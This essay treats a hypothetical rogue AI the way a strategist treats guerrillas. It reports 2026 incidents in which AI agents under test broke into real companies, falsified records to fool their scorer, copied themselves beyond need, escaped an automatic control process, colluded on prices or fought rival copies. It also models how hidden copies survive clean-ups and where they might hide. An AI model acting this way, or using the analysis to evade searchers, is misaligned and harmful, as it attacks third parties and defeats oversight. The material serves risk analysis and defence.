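Malware is much simpler than an AI agent, so two incidents that came to light in July 2026 are a closer comparison. In both, AI agents being tested on their hacking ability entered real companies' systems without permission.

The first involved agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to stay in a sealed environment, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI's later technical report on the incident describes several warning signs that preceded the discovery.

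| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took over an internal server that supplied them with software | An alert led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | A second alert revealed the takeover, and OpenAI shut the server down and blocked the route |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
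| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | A third alert, about unusual use of accounts, started a new investigation |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI began to shut the tests down | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion and announced it |

The agents did not hide their activity well. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the agents with an AI system that sorts through security signals and looks for connections between them. The company then used other AI agents to analyse the logs in hours instead of the usual days. At that point it knew that an autonomous AI had attacked it, but not which model it was or who was running it.

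OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it knew about its own agents but not what they had done outside. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found out that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion, because Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials after the attacker used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

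OpenAI therefore had strong signatures more than three weeks before it understood them. Staff had traced the activity in June to a hacking test, where some hacking is normal, and incident responders did not realize that the messages between agents were important. An intruder may not need to be invisible if its activity has an innocent explanation.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim. It is an AI company that uses AI for its defence, which may have made detection easier than elsewhere.

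The second disclosure supports that suspicion. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet, while telling the models there was no connection. The models got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

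In one of these cases, an automated check worked much faster. A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the library's security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real computers had downloaded and run it.

Neither group of agents was trying to survive in hiding for long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim was to fool the program that scored their test. They tried to hide some things from that program, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. But most of their activity stopped when their test runs ended. In Anthropic's cases, the models were looking for a secret that the test required them to find,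 and none tried to copy itself out.

This makes it hard to say how well a rogue AI would hide. Agents that cared about staying hidden would presumably make less noise, so the incidents may understate how well such agents could hide. But these agents ran on their developers' hardware, and having to find or pay for their own would have exposed them further. The developers also had records of what the agents had done. Anthropic discovered its three cases by reading such records, which nobody would have for an AI that had been running elsewhere for months.

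### How far networks resemble mountains

Guerrillas can rely on a mountain to stay where it is, but an AI hiding on a computer depends on a machine whose owner can inspect it, repair it or switch it off. Unlike a mountain, many computers also keep logs, so even if the AI avoids notice at first, a searcher may discover its movements long afterwards.

Searchers can also examine many computers at once. Microsoft distributes a tool for removing malicious software through Windows' automatic updates, so once the company can recognise a worm, it can search for that worm on every machine that accepts the updates. An army that finds one guerrilla camp cannot search every other valley at once. In Deitchman's model, aiming just one shot in a hundred greatly reduced the value of hiding, and a signature shared by every copy of an AI could let searchers aim at all of them.

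The signature has to be specific, though. Suppose 100 hidden copies are running among a million servers, and a test for suspicious behaviour catches 99% of the copies but also flags 1% of the innocent servers. It finds 99 copies and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and staff may stop taking them seriously. If the test flags only one innocent server in 100,000, it raises about ten false alarms and the search becomes easy. An exact match with a known file can be that precise, but it works only for copies that have not changed. Unusual traffic or power use is much more ambiguous.

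The OpenAI incident also showed how an AI, unlike a virus, can get around a repair. OpenAI blocked its agents' route to the internet on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way out. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, but they must install the repair on every vulnerable machine, while an intruder needs only one machine without it.

Nobody can search the whole internet, either. The Conficker logs covered about 34,000 separately run networks, and each operator could act only on its own network. This fragmented ownership is probably the closest counterpart to rough terrain, because it slows a search even when the searcher knows what to look for. It could also hinder an AI that tried to control the whole internet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable group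 of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that cybersecurity experts doubt this, partly because the internet's infrastructure is so fragmented and partly because such a botnet would need so many resources.

The greater difficulty for a rogue AI is that the best places to hide are poor places to run. A cheap TV box may go years without an update, but it typically has only a few gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model. Servers with enough memory are expensive, and their owners tend to watch them. Guerrillas face a similar choice between bare mountains and fertile valleys. An AI would find the most useful cover on machines that are neglected but powerful enough to run it. The number of these machines grows as models shrink and old GPUs pass to less careful owners.

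## Self-copying as a counterpart to dispersion

Any hiding place can fail, so guerrillas spread out so that an army that finds one band does not find them all. Fidel Castro's rebels in Cuba nearly lost their war at the start because they had not yet spread out. In December 1956, 82 of them landed from one yacht, and three days later the army surprised them while they were still together. Only about twenty regrouped in the mountains. If they had been living as eight bands in eight valleys, the army would have had to find and defeat each band separately.

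Spreading out also makes guerrillas slower and weaker. Ten bands of ten cannot storm a post that a hundred fighters could take together, and gathering them may take days, during which the army may notice them moving. Mao Zedong compared a guerrilla commander to a fisherman, who must be able to cast his net wide and then pull it in. Orders also travel slowly between scattered units. In Malaya in the early 1950s, communist guerrillas relied on jungle couriers, and an order from their leaders could take months to reach distant units.

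A band that cannot wait for orders needs someone who can recruit, keep discipline and judge when to fight. Insurgents call such people cadres. A good cadre takes years to train, and a shortage of them limits how many bands a force can sustain.

A copy of an AI is comparable to a trained cadre but takes only hours to make. It starts with everything the original learned in training, and if the original's notes are copied too, it also has a record of what the original has done since. Copies can exchange messages within a second, and a hundred of them on three continents can work on the same target without travelling. Dispersion is therefore much easier for software than for guerrillas. The protection it gives depends on whether searchers find the copies one at a time or all at once.

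### A model of copying and removal

Biologists use the birth–death model to describe populations that start small, and it suits self-copying software reasonably well. Suppose each copy makes another working copy at a rate r, and searchers remove each copy at a rate d. If r is 0.20 per day, a copy makes a new one every five days on average. If d is 0.06 per day, a copy lasts about 17 days on average. Starting from n copies, the expected number after t days is:

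N(t) = n e^((r − d)t)

At these rates the expected number doubles about every five days, and five copies become 10,000 in about 54 days.

A line of copies can still die out early through bad luck. Let q be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually disappears. Searchers may remove that copy before it reproduces, which has probability d/(r + d). Otherwise it makes a second copy first, and then both copies' lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

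q = d/(r + d) + q² × r/(r + d)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/r. The chance that a line eventually dies out is d/r if r is larger than d, and 1 otherwise. A group of n copies disappears only if all n lines die out, so when r is larger than d, its chance of dying out is (d/r)^n, as long as copies are lost independently of each other.

With r = 0.20 and d = 0.06, the chance that the population dies out is 30% starting from one copy, 9% from two and 0.24% from five. Searchers therefore have by far their best chance of eliminating it in the first few days. The calculation partly supports Segerie's argument that one surviving copy is enough for an AI to spread again. A single copy that survived a clean-up would have a 70% chance of starting a new population, but only if r and d were unchanged.

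Copying protects a population well against separate losses but poorly against a shared one. Suppose that defenders find something all the copies have in common and release a fix that raises d to 0.25 everywhere. Removal is now faster than copying, so the population will die out however large it is. If there are 10,000 copies, the expected number falls by about 5% a day and reaches one after about 184 days (the natural logarithm of 10,000, divided by 0.05). By then there is about an 82% chance that none is left. A population of a million would last only about 92 days longer.

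But the fix has to reach nearly every machine. If 1% of the copies are on machines that nobody updates, those 100 copies keep the old rates. If they can find more such machines, they will be back to 10,000 in about 33 days. Real clean-ups can also be much slower than in the example. At the Conficker worm's typical rate of decline, 10,000 copies would take nearly twenty years to fall to one.

The model keeps r and d constant, which is unrealistic over long periods. Copying should slow as suitable machines run out, and removal should speed up as a growing population attracts attention. Nobody has measured either rate for an AI running outside human control. Laboratory experiments give some idea of r, but much less of d.

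### Tests of copying

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills an AI would need to spread by itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided these skills into obtaining money or compute, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping access to those machines for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, often with simulated versions of services such as banks and cloud companies. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when they used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

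Those scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score above 50%. This is a sensible way to detect early signs of an ability, but nine conspicuous failures might expose an AI in hiding. The models also had trouble passing identity checks at financial services and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

RepliBench tested these skills separately, and an AI that does well on each may still fail when it has to combine them. If an AI has a 60% chance of success at each of four steps and gets one try at each, it completes all four only 13% of the time. AISI's *RepliBench*, the post that accompanied the tests, claims only that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself.

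AISI found that on 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves and staying installed, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also cautioned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being prompted.

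Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to one machine and told it to break into another, copy a model there and start it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
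|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

In the often-quoted 81% result, Opus 4.6 installed an open-weight model from Alibaba rather than copying itself, because its own weights are on company servers it had no access to. The clearest case of self-copying is Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse. It is fairly small and runs on a single data-centre GPU.

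Leaving out refusals makes sense for a rogue AI, which would presumably not refuse to carry out its own plan. The rate for all runs is more relevant to a person misusing a model as its developer released it.

Breaking into the target was often easier than copying the model. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 was much better at moving the weights and getting the new copy to run, which are ordinary engineering tasks that developers train models to do well.

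Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, with a single set of instructions. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. Each target had a different security flaw, and each new copy received the original instructions from the one before. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Copying to another country took no longer than copying to a machine in the same room would have, but it put each copy under a different country's laws.

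Palisade had rented all four machines and set each one up so that it could find the next. It reported a single demonstration, so the success rate of such chains is unknown. In a separate test, Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and used them to attack new targets. Excluding refusals, the second link of the chain succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%.

An AI could survive such low rates if its failures had no consequences, because it could keep trying. But suppose a copy tries once a day and succeeds 9% of the time, so that r is about 0.09. If one failure in ten leads to the copy's removal, d is at least 0.091, slightly more than r, and the line will die out even if nobody is otherwise looking for it.

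### Weak targets and explicit instructions

Outside experts objected that Palisade had made the break-ins too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who doubted that large models could move around unnoticed, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, Futurism reported. The targets had deliberate flaws and no web application firewalls or intrusion detection systems. They also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them.

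Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this but reply that such flaws appear regularly in real software, that other research shows AI hacking skills improving anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. They also think copies would be hard to catch, because the agents moved and installed the weights differently from run to run and because companies that work with AI transfer large models all the time.

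They also point to the speed of replication. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security company Mandiant reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That median corresponds to a d of about 0.07, close to the value in the example. Making a copy every hour would put r at 24 a day, which is far higher.

That rate would require a steady supply of suitable machines. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable over the internet and have flaws that current open-weight models can exploit. They gave their agents the target's name, so they did not test whether the agents could find such a server. This obstacle may shrink as models get smaller, and Anthropic has warned that small models may be only months from spreading across household devices, as Nolan (2026) reported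 in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

A study led from the University of Toronto used a larger and more varied network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to devise a separate attack for each machine. They released it in 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and smaller devices. On average, it gained a high level of control over 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. Some lines of copies reached a seventh generation.

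Most devices cannot run a language model, so the worm ran its model on infected machines with GPUs, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. Guan and colleagues point out that the network had no single point of control whose removal would stop the worm. But a copy on a printer can do little once it loses contact with every machine that runs the model, so searchers could disable many copies by concentrating on a few GPU machines.

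Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week is a net growth rate of roughly 0.44 a day, three times the rate in the example. This could not have continued for long in a network of 33 machines. Guan and colleagues had planted known flaws in every machine, as Palisade had, so how well the worm would spread on real networks depends on how many real machines are that easy to enter. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a version that could hide might do better against active defenders.

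Critics also stressed that the researchers had told the agents to replicate. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at a business school, called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In the same article, the consultant Jeff Watkins said criminals using AI agents were a more realistic near-term worry than an AI roaming the internet by itself.

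Air and colleagues agree that they measured only whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to. The ability alone is enough for the danger Watkins describes, because a criminal can tell a model to replicate. A rogue AI would need its own reason to do so, and Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

### Copying without instructions

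*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examined whether models would copy themselves without being told to. The researchers gave 21 models the job of keeping an online service running on a cluster of machines. Each model ran as one of the service's own instances and had permission to start and stop others. In one test, an automatic process kept removing instances. Starting more in the same group helped only briefly, because the process would remove those too. A lasting solution was to set up a separate group that the process did not control, which Zhang and colleagues counted as an escape.

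*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for all 21 models, with ten trials per model.

| Model | Trials with a new copy | Trials with an escape | Trials with more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
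| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the 21 models made more copies than they needed in at least some trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten trials but escaped only twice. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen2.5-72B kept raising its group to nine instances, and the automatic process cut it back each time. Like 82 rebels on one yacht, the nine copies were not dispersed, because they were all in a group that was about to disappear.

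These results are weaker evidence of a drive to survive than they may seem, because the instructions asked the agent to keep the service continuously available, and a human engineer would also have started more instances. But they fit the argument that an agent may copy itself to help with some other goal, even if it has no drive to survive.

The word "copy" also covers two different things here, because the open-weight models ran on the laboratory's own GPUs while the Claude, GPT and Gemini models ran on their developers' servers. A new copy of a Claude agent was therefore only a scaffold without weights, and Anthropic could have stopped every such copy by closing one account.

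Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's success at replicating is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In a test where the service only had to cope with heavy traffic, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials, but Qwen made more copies than needed every time and Claude never did. When the automatic process threatened the service, Claude made too many copies in nine trials and Qwen in none.

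They also report that the threat of a shutdown can override a ban on using extra resources, but the difference they found was one trial in ten, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without the ban, in two with the ban, and in three with both the ban and a warning that failure would lead to a shutdown.

### Clones and cells

Wijk imagined a rogue AI working as dozens or hundreds of separate cells. Underground movements use cells so that a captured member can betray only a few others. The National Liberation Front organised its network in Algiers this way in the 1950s, and most members knew only two or three others. French paratroopers still broke the network in 1957 by arresting and torturing many people and piecing together a chart of the organisation from what they said.

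An AI can arrange its copies in the same way, so that each one stores the addresses of only a few others. This limits what a captured copy can reveal about where the rest are, but not about how they behave. Unlike an army with a prisoner, investigators can run the copy's weights in a sealed environment and test it in thousands of situations, looking for habits and weaknesses that the others will share. If the AI uses a public open-weight model, they can start before they capture a copy.

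Captured copies may not behave naturally. AISI saw some models notice that they were in a simulated environment and then refuse to continue. Copies that have been running for months may also have notes and tools that others lack. But investigators can restart the same copy as often as they like, so they have many chances to find a convincing test.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how alike such copies can be. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started working on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents flooded a shared system that had limited capacity. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. If one hidden copy chooses a certain server to move to, many others may choose it too, and a searcher would only need to watch that server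 to find them.

Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. A rogue AI's copies would also gradually build up different histories, but they would all run on the same model unless the AI found a way to change that.

Living things avoid some of this danger because their offspring differ, so a disease that kills most of a population may spare a few. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copies of a weight file are exact, so models that spread this way have no inherited variation and cannot evolve. Hintze also tried methods that produce variation. In the simplest, a tiny language model writes a program that builds and trains its successor, and occasional errors in writing it act as mutations. In three generations, between 14 and 15 of every 20 offspring were exact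 copies, and none of the others worked. When Hintze added text that the program ignored, one mutation in that text was harmless and passed to later generations.

Small models improved through selection in some of these experiments, but a large model would have to train each successor on billions of words or word-pieces that it had written. This would take days of GPU time, and the successor would learn only part of what its parent knew. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

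An AI can adapt without changing its weights. By reading published warnings, the worm in Toronto exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Repairing a single flaw may therefore do little to raise d. To raise d for every copy, defenders would need to target something harder for the copies to change, such as a recognisable file, a common source of money or a mistake that the model makes everywhere.

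Defenders might also send a captured copy back to mislead the others, as armies have done with captured guerrillas. In a test by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for the stronger Mythos 5. A group of weaker copies might therefore be fairly easy to fool this way, and a stronger group less so.

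### Conflict between copies

Identical copies of an AI may not be loyal to one another. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by giving three copies of the same model conflicting jobs. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, on a machine that all three could reach. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each of several Claude models.

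Copies of every model soon concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out, and disguised their own work so the others would leave it alone. Some wrote self-replicating malware to do this. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended either with one copy winning by force or with no settlement.

Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of the runs. They apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked a human to decide. In several runs they held a contest to see which version of the software ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assigned jobs. However, copies of Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview sometimes locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic concluded that greater ability does not by itself make models better at working together.

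The copies had the same weights, but their instructions gave them different goals. Whether a rogue AI's copies would fight each other depends on the AI's goals. If its goal is a particular change in the world, all the copies have reason to work for it. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, or to finish a job it treats as its own, two copies that need the same GPU are rivals. Guerrillas face this problem too. In 1986 the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka largely destroyed TELO, another Tamil group fighting the same government.

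Agents can also cooperate against their makers' wishes. In Anthropic's simulated market, rival sellers that were each supposed to maximise their own profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In OpenAI's July incident, agents adopted attack methods that other agents had suggested. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. It suggests that agents already misbehaving may have been especially open to such proposals because the proposals helped justify their behaviour.

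Even copies willing to cooperate may do so badly. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, and the facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. In another Anthropic test, agents built a game together. They completed a smaller share of their proposed changes as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents, and this share fell most steeply for older models.

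Copies did better when they could divide a job into independent parts. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, sharing their findings on a forum, and found 266. Separate agents with fixed areas to search found 21 using about a quarter of the computing effort, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. About half of the group's finds lay outside the areas the separate agents searched, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient.

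Dispersed copies are well suited to searching for flaws because one copy's mistake does not spoil another's work. Mistakes do more damage in a hidden organisation, where copies share money, machines and secrets and so depend on one another's judgement. A quarrel between two of them could expose both.

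## Stolen and rented compute as supply

Guerrillas seldom make their own weapons. They capture them from the army, buy them from smugglers or get them from a foreign government, and they live largely on food and money from the people around them. Mao Zedong wrote in 1936 that his army had a claim on the output of the arsenals of London and Hanyang, which the enemy's own transport corps would deliver. In Colombia, the FARC taxed coca growers and traders. In the 1980s, the United States gave Afghan rebels anti-aircraft missiles they could not have made themselves.

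In August 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a Senate committee that the communist forces in South Vietnam needed only about 15 tons of outside supplies a day, not counting food. American estimates put those forces at nearly 300,000 people, so each needed about 50 grams a day. A few lorries could carry the total, which helps explain why bombing the supply routes did not end the war. That was enough only because the villages of South Vietnam provided much of the rest.

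A rogue AI mainly needs compute, which it could steal, as guerrillas steal weapons. But unlike a stolen rifle, a hijacked server stays with its owner, who can still unplug it.

### What a day's work takes

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens an agent uses in a day roughly measures how much supply it needs.

Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes a demanding job in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. In two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code, for about $20,000 in fees. Carlini reported that together they wrote about 140 million tokens and read about 2 billion. If all 16 worked throughout, each cost about $89 a day,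 wrote roughly 625,000 tokens a day and read about 14 times as many.

An AI that was only hiding could manage with much less compute, just as guerrillas can manage with fewer supplies between fights. It would need more whenever it had to break into a new machine, earn money or respond to a search.

### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's warning about household devices came with a study, published on 12 October 2026, of whether an AI could spread without using a data centre. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of the company's Frontier Red Team bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and held two layers of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion weights. A layer is one stage of the model's calculation, and each box passed its result to the next. Together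 they produced 0.39 tokens a second.

At that speed, $825 of hardware produces about 33,700 tokens a day. The boxes would take more than 18 days to write what one of Carlini's agents wrote in a day, and they would also have to process everything that agent read.

GLM-5.2, a far larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, costs $4.40 per million output tokens, according to the newsletter Latent Space. At that price, the same 33,700 tokens cost about 15 cents. If each TV box draws five watts, the 15 boxes use 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost an American household about 30 cents. Running a model this way therefore makes little economic sense for anyone who has to pay for the electricity, let alone the boxes, but a thief pays for neither.

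Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could install an AI on unfamiliar machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, Alibaba's nine-billion-weight model, succeeded on eight of nine kinds of hardware. These ranged from a small Nvidia board to one of Google's data-centre chips. When each copy left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to Infobae.

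The test of spreading used eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with an administration port open to anyone without a password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each device instead of copying itself, because its own 744 billion weights made it much too large for them.

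No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Zhou and Freeman also let a small model query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but the small model did no better because it could not form useful questions.

The study showed that cheap devices can run a model and that a model can spread through a very weakly protected network, but it did not show one model doing both. The models that could manage the whole process were too big for the devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Anthropic described this gap as a floor and a ceiling that do not yet cross, and called its result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices were so easy to get into.

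Anthropic also projected that if small models keep improving at their past rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, one with fewer than 30 billion weights should be capable enough to replicate by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expected an actual replicator to follow shortly afterwards. They acknowledged that the index is only an approximate guide. A model can improve at mathematics and general knowledge without getting much better at repairing a failed installation on a television box.

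### A botnet's worth of boxes

A model on these machines would spread slowly. Anthropic estimated that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a new copy, which is 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second. Qwen would need 28 to 51 hours. A conventional worm can infect a machine in seconds if it is the kind of machine the worm's author expected.

The boxes in the experiment were also on one local network. Boxes in 15 different homes would have to pass each token's calculation across the internet. If each transfer added a twentieth of a second, the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.3 tokens a second.

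Tom's Hardware argues that all this communication would make the activity very easy to detect. That is probably true of moving the weights, which take up many gigabytes. After that, each machine would pass on only some kilobytes per token, far less than a household uses to stream a film, so an internet provider might notice the installation but miss the later traffic.

Anthropic also estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million boxes, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma if the boxes worked in groups of 15. Together, the copies would produce roughly as much output as 40 H100s, so it would take about 50,000 boxes to match one H100.

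Forty H100s is a small amount of compute, but the botnet would still generate about 4.5 billion tokens a day, as much as roughly 7,000 of Carlini's agents. These tokens would come from a small model, though, and each copy would generate only one token every few seconds. The botnet could try the same simple trick on a great many targets, but it would be poorly suited to a long job in which each step depends on the one before, or to reacting while an administrator is removing it.

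### The warning about the whole internet

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, based his warning about a persistent botnet on the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a group of agents with similar aims but greater ability could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave few details of how this would happen. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) described the October study as apparently the first attempt to explain how it would.

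The botnet in the study runs a model on the devices it controls, but the incident suggests a different kind. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's servers. Agents like them could control millions of devices without installing a model on any of them, just as criminals now control botnets from a few computers. They would have plenty of compute until somebody shut down the servers. A botnet that carried its own model would not depend on those servers, but it would have only the equivalent of a few dozen GPUs.

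Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, made a related point in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Ordinary botnets cost their operators little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and compute, a dependence Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can monitor its use and cut off access. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids that control but still has to pay for compute.

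The October study shows how an AI might ease that constraint by stealing compute, and how little it would get from household devices.

Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers, without taking over the whole internet. Amodei's estimate of the damage is therefore easier to defend than his description of how the agents would cause it. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up of devices such as home routers and cameras, disrupted Amazon, Reddit and Twitter for many users without running any AI.

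Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, criticised Anthropic's experiment in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear but thought the term was misleading here, because spreading parts of a model over several machines is unlike a worm, which puts a complete copy of itself on each. Bailey thought a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Bailey noted that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind of processor. AI could do that work, which would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" without creating a new kind of attack.

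If Bailey is right about the small program, most infected devices would add little to the AI's compute, but they would still be useful for reaching other machines or disguising where traffic comes from.

Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, took the forecast more seriously and told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people see open weights as the danger. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the forecast and the framing, but it does not affect the measurements, which count against the idea of a powerful AI running on television boxes.

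### Hijacked servers and stolen accounts

One H100 provides as much compute as 50,000 TV boxes, so an AI looking for compute would do far better in a data centre. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that a replicator might instead be a strong hacking model that breaks into data centres, or one that "scams people for compute credits". The experiments tested neither possibility.

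Criminals have been stealing compute for years to mine cryptocurrency, which gives some evidence of how much a thief can get. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil examined 1.2 million malicious mining programs spanning 12 years. They traced payments to the criminals' accounts and linked more than 4.4% of all Monero, a cryptocurrency popular with such groups, to illicit mining.

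That is a substantial share, but Monero is unusually easy to mine with stolen machines. Its designers wanted ordinary processors to be able to compete, and each infected computer can contribute separately, even if it is slow or often switched off. A large AI model, however, needs more memory than most infected computers have.

Stolen cloud accounts can provide better machines. In 2022 the security company Sysdig estimated that a group called TeamTNT had earned about $8,100 by mining on other people's cloud accounts, while costing the victims about $430,000, or $53 for each dollar earned. Mining wasted most of the value of that compute, and an AI that could use the compute directly would not have to turn it into money first. At a round $3 an hour for each GPU, $430,000 would rent 16 H100s for a year.

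The thieves would probably have found it harder to get GPUs than ordinary processors. Cloud companies often limit how many GPUs a customer can start without asking, and a customer who normally spends $200 a month is likely to question a bill for $20,000.

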